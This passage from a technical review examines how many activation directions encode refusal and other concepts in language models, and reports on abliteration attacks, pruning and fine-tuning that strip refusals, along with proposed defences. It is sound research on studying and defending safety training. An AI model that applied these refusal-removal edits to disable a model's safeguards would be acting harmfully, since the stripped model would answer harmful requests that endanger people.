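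With 4,000 examples and no shear, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs, and a weak shear of 0.25 made no difference. With a shear of 0.5 or more, it ran at least two rounds in all 20. With a shear of 1, it averaged 5.75 rounds, even though the experiment capped the count at eight. At two directions a round, that would suggest more than eleven dimensions in a space that has only four. This can happen because the copied procedure does not make each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones, so it can remove the same direction more than once.

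Small samples distort the count as well. With 500 examples, nine of the 20 runs went past the first round without any shear.

Sampling error can also make a one-dimensional property appear to occupy more than one dimension. In another test, the activation consisted of 1,024 independent random numbers, and the label depended only on the first. Jin and colleagues estimated the difference between the class averages from 100 examples and projected out that direction. A fresh probe still detected the label with an AUROC of 0.881. When they used 8,000 examples, the AUROC was 0.572, and when they deleted the first number itself, it was 0.499. If a label remains readable after one direction is removed, the only reason may therefore be that the direction was estimated from too few examples.

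To make the count independent of the coordinates, the procedure has to measure lengths and angles relative to how the activations vary, as whitening does in LEACE. With this change, the eight-dimensional example gave a count of two in every trial. But Jin and colleagues point out that this is one of many ways to measure lengths and angles, and that nothing identifies it as the right one for a concept.

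A released model's coordinates are fixed, so the count can fairly describe that model under one procedure, even if different coordinates would give a different count. But it doesn't help estimate how hard the property is to remove, because the coordinates that training produces can already make the count misleading. In both GloVe and BERT, a rank-one edit did what took INLP dozens of rounds.

### How many directions does refusal have?

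Published estimates of how many directions refusal occupies range from one to eleven, and most of them count different things. Arditi and colleagues provided evidence about edit rank by erasing the difference between class averages, the same direction used in mean projection, which removed most refusals in many models.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute the idea that a single direction controls refusal. They used gradients, rather than a comparison of averages, to search for directions with two effects. Adding the direction makes the model refuse, and projecting it out makes the model answer harmful requests while changing little else. They then looked for "concept cones", which contain every combination of a few perpendicular directions with weights of zero or more. All the directions in a cone are supposed to have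 both effects. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, particularly in smaller models.

Each direction in a five-dimensional cone is supposed to work alone, so an edit of rank one is still enough, and an editor doesn't have to remove all five dimensions. The cone also gives a searcher more directions to choose from, which if anything makes removal easier.

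A cone doesn't require a multidimensional mechanism either. Suppose a harmful request adds one unit to each of two entries of the activation, and a later component triggers a refusal when their sum exceeds 1.5. The sum is 2, so the model refuses. Projecting out either entry lowers the sum to 1. Projecting out a direction between them lowers it further, down to 0 for (1, 1)/√2. So projecting out any direction in this two-dimensional cone stops the refusal, and adding any of them promotes it. But harmful requests move the activation along a single direction, and the later component reads that same direction. Directions at the edges of this cone work least well, and Wollschläger and colleagues observed the same in theirs.

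They also found refusal directions exactly perpendicular to the difference between the averages, which is better evidence against the single-direction view. The two-entry example can't account for this, because its only perpendicular direction is (1, −1)/√2, and removing it leaves the sum at 2. But removing such a direction in a real model also weakened the mean-difference direction in later layers, which may be why the model stopped refusing.

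To rule this out, they searched for directions that are "representationally independent", meaning that removing one doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the activations at any layer. They found several, and removing any one of them stopped more refusals than removing a random direction, though the effect declined with each successive direction. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the mean difference.

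This result conflicts with a strict reading of Arditi and colleagues' claim, in which refusal depends on only one direction, but it is compatible with their finding that removing one direction is often enough. It also doesn't show that the model has backup copies of refusal, because if one direction could fully replace another, removing either alone would change nothing. A single later component might still combine all these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

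The figure of eleven comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which computes a separate mean difference for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contain harmful requests, and others contain questions too incomplete to answer, requests beyond the model's abilities, or harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, most pairs of these mean differences had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6.

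The number eleven largely reflects the study's design. A label with 11 kinds of refusal and one harmless class has 12 values, so the rule from the previous section allows up to 11 dimensions, while the label "refused or not" needs only one. The directions could have coincided, so the finding that they didn't is informative, but it is about how kinds of refusal differ from each other.

Adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect on refusal rates. The test set was built so that each model started out refusing half the prompts it should refuse and half of those it should answer. In Gemma, every direction raised both figures above 90%. Part of this agreement is a ceiling effect, since the model refuses almost everything at those strengths. The direction for incomplete questions was an exception, leaving Qwen-7B-Chat at 50% and 47%. The wording of the refusals differed more than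 their frequency. For example, adding the direction from requests that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that the model is not human.

Removal separates the directions much more clearly. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding one unit along either also adds half a unit along the other, and a stronger dose makes up the shortfall. Projecting out one of them leaves 75% of the other's squared length. On a test pool covering all the categories, removing the direction from any single category undid at most 14% of Gemma's refusals and 39% of Llama's. The results for Qwen ranged from 1% to 74%. (The paper also describes the safety direction as removing most safety refusals, which is hard to square with the 2% it undid in Gemma on this pool.)

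But one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets undid 81% of the refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. The edit had rank one in every case, but the range of examples used to compute the direction changed. This suggests that the difference comes from how hard a working direction is to find rather than from the number of dimensions. An analysis with sparse autoencoders is consistent with this, because it found a core of features that all the categories share and a longer list of features specific to a few.

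*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) instead counts the principal components needed to account for 80% of the variance in activations among refused requests. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Mistaken refusals of harmless requests need substantially more components than refusals of harmful ones. But the variance includes every difference between prompts, such as topic and length, so a high count may mean only that the harmless requests were more varied. The paper's warning that removing too few directions could miss the relevant ones is reasonable, but the guarding rank could still be one.

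*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) measures how much of the meaning of refusal a subspace can reproduce when used to steer a model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, five dimensions did not capture the full meaning of refusals in general, non-safety contexts. Making a model produce every kind of refusal may well take more dimensions than stopping it from refusing, so this result is also compatible with a successful one-direction removal.

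## Do redundant or distributed encodings make removal expensive?

Storing a property twice doesn't necessarily make it harder to remove. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example. Let y be +1 in formal contexts and −1 in informal ones, and suppose a layer computes two numbers that both equal y, so its activation is h = (y, y). Suppose also that a probe uses only the first number. If an editor sets that number to zero, the activation becomes (0, y), and a new probe can read formality from the second number without any loss.

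A rank-one edit can still delete both copies. The activation takes only the values (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which lie on one line, so projecting out the direction (1, 1)/√2 moves both values to (0, 0). As with the eight entries in an earlier example, the editor wouldn't need to know how many copies there were. Exact copies in one layer therefore protect a property against a badly chosen direction, but not against linear removal in general.

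### Copies that depend on context

Copies are a better protection when they are active in different contexts. Suppose that h = (y, 0) in letters and (0, y) in essays, and that half the examples are letters. The difference between the class averages still points along (1, 1). Projecting it out gives

letters: y(1/2, −1/2)
essays: y(−1/2, 1/2)

These shifts cancel in the pooled average, as the English and Russian ones did earlier. But a reader that also has access to the context can recover y exactly by subtracting the second number from the first in letters and the first from the second in essays. To stop such a reader, the editor has to delete both dimensions, because formality moves letters only along (1, 0) and essays only along (0, 1).

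Whether the rank-one edit changes the model's behaviour depends on how later layers use the two numbers. A component that adds them gets y before the edit and zero after it, in both contexts. If one component handles letters and reads only the first number, it gets y/2 after the edit, which may be enough for it to keep working.

With m equally common contexts, each using its own dimension, the pooled edit leaves a fraction 1 − 1/m of the signal along each context's own dimension, which is half for two contexts and 90% for ten. Removing the signal completely from ten contexts takes a rank-ten edit, which is still small. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, it removes on average about 0.24% of the squared length of an unrelated, randomly chosen direction. The main extra work is in the search, since the editor needs formal and informal examples from every context. An editor who doesn't know about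 one of the contexts will probably leave its copy in place.

Refusal seems to be encoded in partly overlapping directions, rather than exact copies or fully separate ones. If the 11 refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* all had the same length and every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is typical of the measured values, projecting out their average would leave about 45% of each direction's squared length. Projecting out just one direction would leave 75% of the squared length of each of the others. This difference would help explain why the direction computed from all 11 sets of prompts undid so many more refusals than a direction from one set.

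The same paper reports that after the safety direction was removed, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests it should decline for other reasons, such as incomplete questions. One would expect this from partly separate copies, although the paper's figures for this direction are hard to reconcile with each other.

### Reading a property again after deleting a direction

Jiang tested whether deleting a probe's direction removes the information the probe read. The experiments used small models trained to keep track of a changing state. One task was to track whether a string of zeros and ones had so far contained an odd number of ones (its parity), another was to track how deeply a sequence of brackets was nested, and a third was to track which of six orderings a series of rearrangements had produced. The models included transformers and other designs such as Mamba, which updates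 a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

After projecting out the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations. On brackets, the new probe for a transformer matched the original's accuracy of 1.000. On parity, the accuracy for a Mamba model went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 training runs, deleting one direction changed probe accuracy by at most 0.02. For a label with several values, deleting all the directions that a probe used didn't prevent a new probe from recovering the label either.

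The edit's effect on task performance was a poor guide to whether it had removed the information. On brackets, deleting one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly. On the other two tasks, the small models lost at most 4.9%. Either outcome is possible in the two-copy example. The property is still available after one number is deleted, but performance collapses if a later component reads that number and stays the same if it reads the other.

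Editing a single direction can also have no effect because it barely changes the activations. In a pretrained Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but this doesn't show that the model could perform as well without parity information.

To test that, Jiang used INLP, the repeated-removal method from the previous section, and deleted all the collected directions from the running model. The loss in relative accuracy is the drop in accuracy divided by the gap between normal accuracy and guessing. In the small models, the erasure caused a loss of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten model-task combinations on parity and orderings. Deleting random subspaces of the same size caused a loss of at most 0.039.

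Two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy on parity after targeted erasure, but less than 0.03 after erasure of random subspaces of the same size. Each average covers only four training runs, and the targeted results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. Across both tasks that Jiang ran on these models, only 4 of 16 erasures reduced the probe to guessing before reaching the limit of 256 directions, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds. The comparison with random subspaces is much less clear on brackets, because deleting a random third of Pythia's dimensions alone caused a loss of 0.418.

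Jiang infers that the larger models store parity more redundantly because it is harder to erase from them. That may be right, but the number of directions INLP removes is weak evidence for it, especially since parity has only two values, so a rank-one edit can make it undetectable to linear probes on the pooled data. The erasures show that the models relied on information beyond the first probe's direction, but not that removing this information requires hundreds of dimensions.

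In one Mamba run, removing only 23 directions with INLP reduced a new parity probe's score to 0.514, but the model still solved the task. It may have used a nonlinear encoding at that layer, or information that reached the output by another route.

### How repeated openings could concentrate refusal

If copies that vary with context make removal harder, developers might be able to train them into a model deliberately. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) suggests that ordinary safety training tends to do the opposite because the refusals in the training data often begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry".

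A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with an output vector for that token. Suppose that w(r) is the output vector for r, the first token of a training refusal. The change in the final activation that most quickly makes r more likely is

w(r) − Σ p(k)w(k)

where p(k) is the probability that the model currently gives to token k. If every refusal starts with "I", the first term is the same for every harmful prompt, whether it concerns explosives or fraud. Unless the second term cancels it, training pushes all these activations in a similar direction.

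Training acts on the weights and changes the activations only indirectly, so this argument is a first approximation. Labunets checked it on OLMo-2 1B, an open-weight chat model with 16 layers, by taking one tiny training step for each prompt and recording how the activations moved. At the middle layer used to find the refusal direction, steps towards refusals moved the activations along that direction on average, while steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way.

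Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank. This is the sum of a matrix's squared entries divided by its squared largest singular value, which is the largest sum of squares that the rows can have along any one direction. Now make a table with one row for each refusal and one column for each token in the vocabulary, and put a 1 in the column for the refusal's first token. With N refusals, the squared entries add up to N. The columns are perpendicular, since each row contains only one 1, so the squared largest singular value is the count of the most common token. Therefore

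stable rank = N / (count of the most common token) = 1 / (its frequency)

The stable rank of a set of refusals depends on how many different openings they have and how evenly those openings are used. For 80 refusals that all start the same way, the stable rank is 1. With eight openings used ten times each, it is 8. With 16 openings, one of which is used for half the refusals, it is only 2.

Deleting the best single direction from a matrix with stable rank s leaves a fraction 1 − 1/s of its total squared length. This matches the example with m contexts, where the stable rank is m. A single direction therefore captures less of a matrix with a higher stable rank, but stable rank doesn't measure how much of the remainder affects the model's behaviour.

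The model also may not preserve the variety in its training targets. Labunets proves that multiplying by an invertible matrix changes the stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the most to the least that the matrix stretches any vector. This bound is weak, since κ = 10 allows a factor of 100. The measured changes were much smaller. Between the last layer and the middle one, the stable rank of the gradients roughly doubled, while the stable rank of the resulting activation changes fell by about 17% on average.

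For refusal itself, Labunets subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the activation for each harmful prompt. The resulting matrices, each built from 60 prompts, had stable ranks of about 1 to 3. A large shift shared by all the harmful prompts is enough to produce such low values, so they partly reflect the difference already found between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts.

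### Training with varied openings

In the main test of this account, Labunets fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2 1B to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy was trained on refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, used about equally often. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Those trained with more first tokens had a higher stable rank, and deleting one direction undid fewer of their refusals.

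Labunets also followed two of these models through training. The edit lowered the refusal rate by up to 0.55 with eight openings and up to 0.375 with 16, a difference of seven refusals on 40 questions. In both models, the edit became less effective as training went on, so the advantage of varied openings depends partly on when in training someone measures it.

This is evidence that the wording of refusals can change how concentrated they are, but it comes from one small model and a few dozen prompts. Labunets analyses only the first token of each refusal and only supervised training, in which a model imitates written answers. Many chat models also go through reinforcement learning, which might shape refusal differently. The defence may be stronger in practice than it looks in this study, because the editor computed the direction from the same prompts used to test it. A direction computed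 from other prompts might work less well.

Labunets didn't test edits that delete several directions, which is the most important gap. A table of first tokens with 16 different openings has rank 16 at most. If the model's refusals varied only as much as that table does, deleting 16 of the model's 2,048 dimensions would be enough to remove them. That would be a larger edit, but not necessarily a harmful one. It would fail if the 16 dimensions also carried other abilities, as the 17 dimensions for part of speech did in LLaMA and Pythia, or if deleting them didn't work on new prompts. Labunets notes both conditions and thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

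### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the whole refusal rather than just its first word. They trained models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain why the request is unethical. The training data contained 4,289 harmful prompts paired with such refusals and 5,711 ordinary questions with answers. They then deleted one refusal direction from each model, choosing the one that reduced refusals most while keeping at least 70% of the answers coherent.

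The table gives refusal rates on 550 harmful questions, and the effect of the edit on MMLU, the test of general knowledge mentioned earlier:

| Model | Original refusals, before → after edit | Extended refusals, before → after edit | MMLU change, original | MMLU change, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% | −0.7 | −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% | −1.6 | −0.5 |
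| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% | −1.3 | −5.2 |

The edit lowered refusals by about 80 percentage points in the original models but by at most 9.1 points in the retrained ones. The original models stayed fully coherent after the edit, while 89.1% to 98.7% of the retrained models' answers were coherent. Retraining lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points, though it also made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

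Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the safety signal over more dimensions. This fits Labunets's account, since a refusal that starts with an overview of the topic will start differently for different topics. But refusal may also be harder to remove because it now shares directions with other abilities. The MMLU losses in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B support this second explanation, in which removing refusal damages other abilities rather than requiring a higher-rank edit. In Qwen2.5-3B, the edit did almost no damage and still failed, so shared directions are unlikely to be the full explanation.

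A third possibility is that the editor searched for the direction too early in the text. The candidate directions came from activations on the prompt, before the model had written anything. In a model that starts with a neutral overview, the refusal may be determined later, when a direction computed from the prompt is less relevant. If so, the training mainly makes an effective direction harder to find.

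The activation measurements don't distinguish between these explanations. The edit reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by 37.8% in the original Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 13.4% after the retraining. But projecting out the difference between two averages at the layer where they are measured always reduces the distance between them to zero. A single direction is therefore always enough to remove the distance at a given layer, and the distance that remained shows only that the chosen direction was a poor match for the difference there.

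### Spreading refusal over neurons

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, tried to build redundancy at the level of neurons. Their method, Distributed Safety Alignment, identifies the neurons that contribute most to refusal and switches them off during training, along with a random selection of the others at each step. The model must therefore learn to refuse without depending on any small group of neurons. After training, all the neurons are active again.

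The method was effective against pruning, in which an attacker switches off the neurons that matter most for refusal. Under the strongest pruning attack, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 279 of 313 prompts, while the retrained model did so for 9. Retraining reduced the number from 176 to 7 for Llama-3.2-3B. When Xie and colleagues pruned the most important neurons of the retrained Qwen model and then pruned their replacements too, it continued to refuse. But much of this protection may come from the additional safety training, because Qwen models trained without one or both of the method's ways of switching neurons off still gave only 21 to 38 harmful answers.

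Deleting the refusal direction gave a very different result. The retrained Qwen model answered 289 of 313 harmful prompts, barely fewer than the original's 299. Xie and colleagues hadn't trained their models against this edit, and they call the method's performance "competitive", which overstates the Qwen result. In Llama-3.2-3B, retraining reduced the number of prompts answered from 133 to 17. More conventional safety training reduced it to 55, so redundancy may account for only part of the improvement.

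A small example reproduces the Qwen result. Suppose 100 neurons each add (0.01y, 0) to the residual stream, for a total of (y, 0). Switching off any ten of them leaves 90% of the signal, but projecting out (1, 0) removes all of it. Xie and colleagues didn't measure how many directions the replacement neurons wrote to, so it isn't known whether the same thing happened in Qwen.

Jiang observed something similar in the transformers trained on brackets, and writes that redundancy across components "does not imply redundancy across directions." The first layer's four attention heads (parallel units that each move information between tokens) had almost identical attention patterns, and Jiang infers that no single head was necessary. But deleting 32 dimensions after that layer reduced relative accuracy by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for a random subspace.

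*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method designed to create redundancy across directions instead. Each round deletes all the refusal directions found so far from the model's activations, so the model must learn to refuse along a new one. The two-copy example suggests a limit to this approach. If the old and new directions respond equally to the same requests in the same layer, their sum is a single direction, and projecting it out deletes both. Additional directions raise the edit rank only if they respond differently to different requests or if the model uses them in different layers.

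Comparing these defences is difficult because researchers have mostly tested each one against a single version of the edit. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes another defence against deleting refusal directions, reviewed earlier evaluations and found none that used more than one attack of this type. A defence may therefore look strong because its designers happened to test a direction it handles well. In the paper's tests on Llama-3.2-1B, resistance to direction removal also gave little protection against further training. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, every defence scored within 0.07 of the undefended model on the paper's measure of harm.

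## What happens when a property is encoded nonlinearly?

A property can be perfectly readable from a model's activations without shifting their average. Suppose a model processes film reviews and one layer computes two numbers. The first, x₁, is +1 for a word of praise such as "good" and −1 for a word of criticism such as "bad". The second, x₂, is +1 in a plain statement and −1 in a negated one. The reviewer's verdict is the product y = x₁x₂, which is +1 for "good" and "not bad" and −1 for "bad" and "not good".

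If the four combinations are equally common, favourable verdicts have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unfavourable ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE leaves every activation unchanged. Multiplying the two numbers still recovers every verdict.

Deleting x₂ hides the verdict from any reader, because praise and criticism are equally common under both verdicts. But the model can then no longer distinguish a plain statement from a negated one. Deleting x₁ also hides the verdict, but it removes the difference between praise and criticism. Deleting any other single direction leaves the verdict recoverable. For example, projecting out (1, 1)/√2 leaves (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which is zero for favourable verdicts and nonzero for unfavourable ones. Even a more elaborate edit can't hide the verdict while preserving an ability that needs both numbers, because multiplying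 them gives the verdict.

### One number spread over many dimensions

A property's intrinsic dimension is the number of values needed to describe it, and its linear dimension is the number of directions an edit must delete to hide it. If the aim is to stop every reader, both are one for the verdict, but the two dimensions can be very different.

Suppose formality affects only how widely the activations scatter. Each of 100 entries is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 in informal contexts and 2 in formal ones. The average activation is zero in both contexts, but the vector's length is close to 10 in informal contexts and close to 20 in formal ones, so the label can be predicted from the length almost without error.

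Projection reduces accuracy to chance here only if it deletes all 100 dimensions. After an editor deletes any 90, the length of what remains still identifies the label about 93% of the time, and after 99, 66% of the time. Rescaling every activation to a length of 15 hides formality in one step, because a vector drawn this way is equally likely to point in any direction whatever the spread, so its direction doesn't reveal the label. This edit discards one number, the length, and keeps everything else.

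The property therefore has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a linear dimension of 100, and how hard it is to remove depends on which edits are allowed. Linear edits matter in practice because an editor can build a projection into a published model's weights, whereas rescaling generally adds a step to the computation. The editor also has to know what kind of encoding to look for. For example, rescaling does nothing to the film reviews, because all four activations already have the same length.

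### What a linear guarantee covers

Linear erasure might still be good enough if everything that later uses the activations is linear. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) test this idea in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. They consider someone who erases gender from a set of activations and then trains a classifier for another task on the result, and they ask whether that classifier's decisions can reveal gender. The classifiers are log-linear, meaning they compute one weighted sum per class and turn the sums into probabilities.

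For tasks with two classes, they prove that the decisions reveal almost nothing about gender, but only to readers that give one of two probabilities, such as 0.75 or 0.25, depending on which side of a boundary the activation falls. Applying one such reader to another's decisions gives a reader of the same kind. So if no reader of this kind can predict gender from the activations, none can predict it from the two-way decisions.

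The film reviews have equal class averages and meet LEACE's condition, but they fail the stricter one. A linear classifier that labels only (1, 1) "favourable" gets three of the four kinds of review right, so its decisions reveal information about the verdict.

A second result covers such cases. Suppose two groups are equally common and no linear classifier beats chance by more than ε at telling them apart. Then the rates at which a two-way linear classifier gives each answer differ between the groups by at most 4ε, summed over the two answers. In the reviews ε is 0.25, so the limit is 1. The classifier reaches this limit because it answers "favourable" for half of the favourable reviews and none of the unfavourable ones, a difference of 0.5 for each answer.

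With more than two classes, even the stricter condition on the activations isn't enough in general. In the reviews, a four-way classifier can compute the scores x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and pick the class with the highest. Each score has the same average for both verdicts, but which score is highest identifies which of the four combinations the review contains, and that determines the verdict. Picking the highest score is the nonlinear step, and a language model takes a similar step whenever it scores all the tokens in its vocabulary and chooses one.

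Ravfogel and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by using RLACE to erase gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, which again left linear probes close to guessing. Two-way classifiers trained to distinguish 15 random pairs of professions leaked very little information about gender. But when they trained classifiers to leak gender through their choice of class, four to eight classes were enough to recover almost all of it. Linear erasure therefore gave poor protection against someone deliberately trying to extract gender, though it worked decently against ordinary two-way classifiers.

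### The price of hiding a property from nonlinear readers

To prevent nonlinear readers from recovering a property, an edit has to make the whole distribution of activations the same for every value of the label. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for an orthogonal projection that does this. The editor chooses how many dimensions to keep, and training adjusts the projection to reduce a distance between the distributions that is zero only when they are identical. On the film reviews, this search could find x₂ and delete one dimension. In the spread example, it would have to delete all 100. The method assumes that some subspace contains all the information about the property. No single number of dimensions to keep is best in every case, because deleting more dimensions hides more of the property but also removes more of the other information in the activations.

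*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces a method, Obliviator, that trains a series of small networks to transform the activations, so it isn't limited to projections. It measures the dependence between the activation and the unwanted label by how strongly smooth functions of the activation can correlate with functions of the label. If no such pair correlates, the activation and the label are independent. Each round reduces this dependence and is meant to preserve the rest of the information. A supervised version also uses the labels of a task whose accuracy the editor wants to protect.

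After each round, Akbari and colleagues test how well several nonlinear classifiers can recover the unwanted label. They plot the best classifier's accuracy against accuracy on the task to show how much task accuracy is lost as more of the label is erased. They erased gender from biographies labelled with 28 professions, and race, as indicated by dialect, from two sets of tweets. After the best earlier methods, the classifiers still scored 12 to 14 percentage points above chance on a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above chance on the original BERT. Obliviator brought them close to chance on all three datasets.

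How much erasure harmed other predictions depended on the model and the sample. Supervised erasure of gender from DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat lowered profession accuracy only mildly, clearly less than it did with BERT. Akbari and colleagues infer from this that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real link between gender and profession. Erasing race did more damage to sentiment prediction when one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones.

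This can only be partly right, because the limit on perfect erasure described earlier implies that some of the loss comes from the labels themselves. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and 75% of the women but 25% of the men are nurses. If the edited activations contain no trace of gender, a classifier that uses them must predict "nurse" at the same rate for women and men. At any such rate, it will be wrong about at least 25% of people, even if the original activations identified every profession perfectly.

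*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) makes the same point in general terms. It treats an activation as a combination of the unwanted concept and everything else. An edit can in principle remove the concept and keep all the rest if the two are independent. When they overlap, part of the rest reveals the concept, so an edit can't remove the concept completely without losing some of the rest.

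Their method trains one network to compress the activation and another to rebuild it from the compressed version together with the concept's value. A penalty discourages the compressed version from depending on the concept. Since the second network is told the concept, the compressed version only has to supply the rest. Simai and colleagues prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the compressed version is independent of the concept, it keeps as much information as any erasure could. Real training doesn't guarantee either condition, but the measured results are good:

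| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | about 76% | 50% to 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66% to 74% |

The ranges for Obliviator cover its supervised and unsupervised versions, and the new method used no profession labels during erasure. Much of the loss Obliviator caused was therefore avoidable. The linear erasures of gender from BERT described earlier left profession accuracy at 77% to 79%, though in slightly different experiments. Hiding gender from nonlinear classifiers as well seems to lower profession accuracy by a few more points, a noticeable but not severe loss.

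*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports a less favourable trade-off with KRaM, an older nonlinear method. In its experiments, KRaM leaked less to nonlinear probes on several datasets, but often did worse on the task for the group with the lowest accuracy.

All these scores come from new classifiers trained on the edited activations. They don't show whether a language model's later layers could still use those activations, and there is little reason to expect those layers to work with Obliviator's output. Simai and colleagues tried a related nonlinear edit inside a working model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make its text less toxic. With the text about equally relevant to the prompt, the edit lowered a toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074. A linear edit, adding a fixed vector, lowered the score nearly as much, to 0.076, but did slightly more harm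 to fluency.

### Is harmless erasure impossible in the nonlinear case?

In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that, outside the linear case, nobody can fully erase a harmful concept without losing benign information. Their theorem concerns all edits that make the activations independent of a label. It states that the edit that moves the activations least, in mean squared distance, replaces each of them with the overall average, which would erase all the information they carry.

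The theorem is false as stated in the paper's first version. Let h = (y, u), where y and u are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Setting the first number to zero makes the activation independent of y and moves it by a mean squared distance of 1. Replacing the whole activation with its average, (0, 0), moves it by a mean squared distance of 2 and needlessly erases u.

The proof incorrectly assumes that the edited activation is constant once the label is known. Independence requires only that the edited activation have the same distribution for every label, and u can still vary within each label.

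A linear edit is enough in that example, but the theorem also fails when the encoding is nonlinear. In the spread example, rescaling every activation to a length of 15 moves it by a mean squared distance of about 26, compared with 250 for replacing it with the average. Erasure still does unavoidable harm in some cases, such as the nurse example, or the film-review example when another ability needs both numbers.

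Yang and colleagues also plot harmful and benign prompts along a few principal components, and a curved boundary separates the two groups. This is weak evidence of nonlinear encoding, because a boundary that looks curved in a few dimensions may be flat in the thousands of dimensions the model uses.

COCA is a proposed training method in which the model learns to name any unsafe concept in a request before answering. It aims to concentrate harmfulness in a linear subspace, and the paper proposing it derives that the covariance between the activations and the harmfulness label lies along one direction. But with a two-valued label, this covariance is always a single vector, however the model encodes the property. In the film reviews, the covariance is zero, yet the verdict can still be read perfectly from the activations.

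The training still worked well. Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B against six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks succeeded 44.9% of the time on average after training on ordinary safety data, and 10.4% after training on COCA's data. The average score on mathematics and coding went from 43.6% to 44.3%. The improvement might come from the explicit reasoning rather than from any change in geometry. If COCA does concentrate harmfulness in one direction, it might make the safeguard easier to delete for someone who can edit the weights. The jailbreak tests don't measure this, because they change only the prompt.

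### Do language models use such features?

The best-known candidates for nonlinear encoding in language models are circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around one circle and the months of the year around another. The paper calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split into two independent features, but the two coordinates of a circle don't, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

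The angle on the circle identifies the day, so the intrinsic dimension is one. Deleting one direction leaves the other coordinate, which still distinguishes most of the days. Deleting both collapses the circle, so the linear dimension is two, which is still a small number of directions to delete.

An earlier version of the paper started a debate about whether such features count as nonlinear. Engels and colleagues write that the debate led to a consensus on splitting the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, and the second is that an activation is a sum of a few features. Circles contradict only the first claim. Engels and colleagues agree that a circle is linear in the sense that a small subspace contains it.

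A circle can still encode a label that doesn't show up in the class averages. Suppose the twelve months are equally common and evenly spaced around a circle. The odd-numbered months and the even-numbered months both average to the centre, so LEACE has nothing to remove, although each month's position shows whether it is odd or even. Deleting one well-chosen direction would hide this by flattening the circle onto a line. January would land on February, December on March, and so on, so each point would stand for one odd month and one even month. This edit has rank one, but the class averages can't be used to find the direction, and deleting it also erases the difference between January and February.

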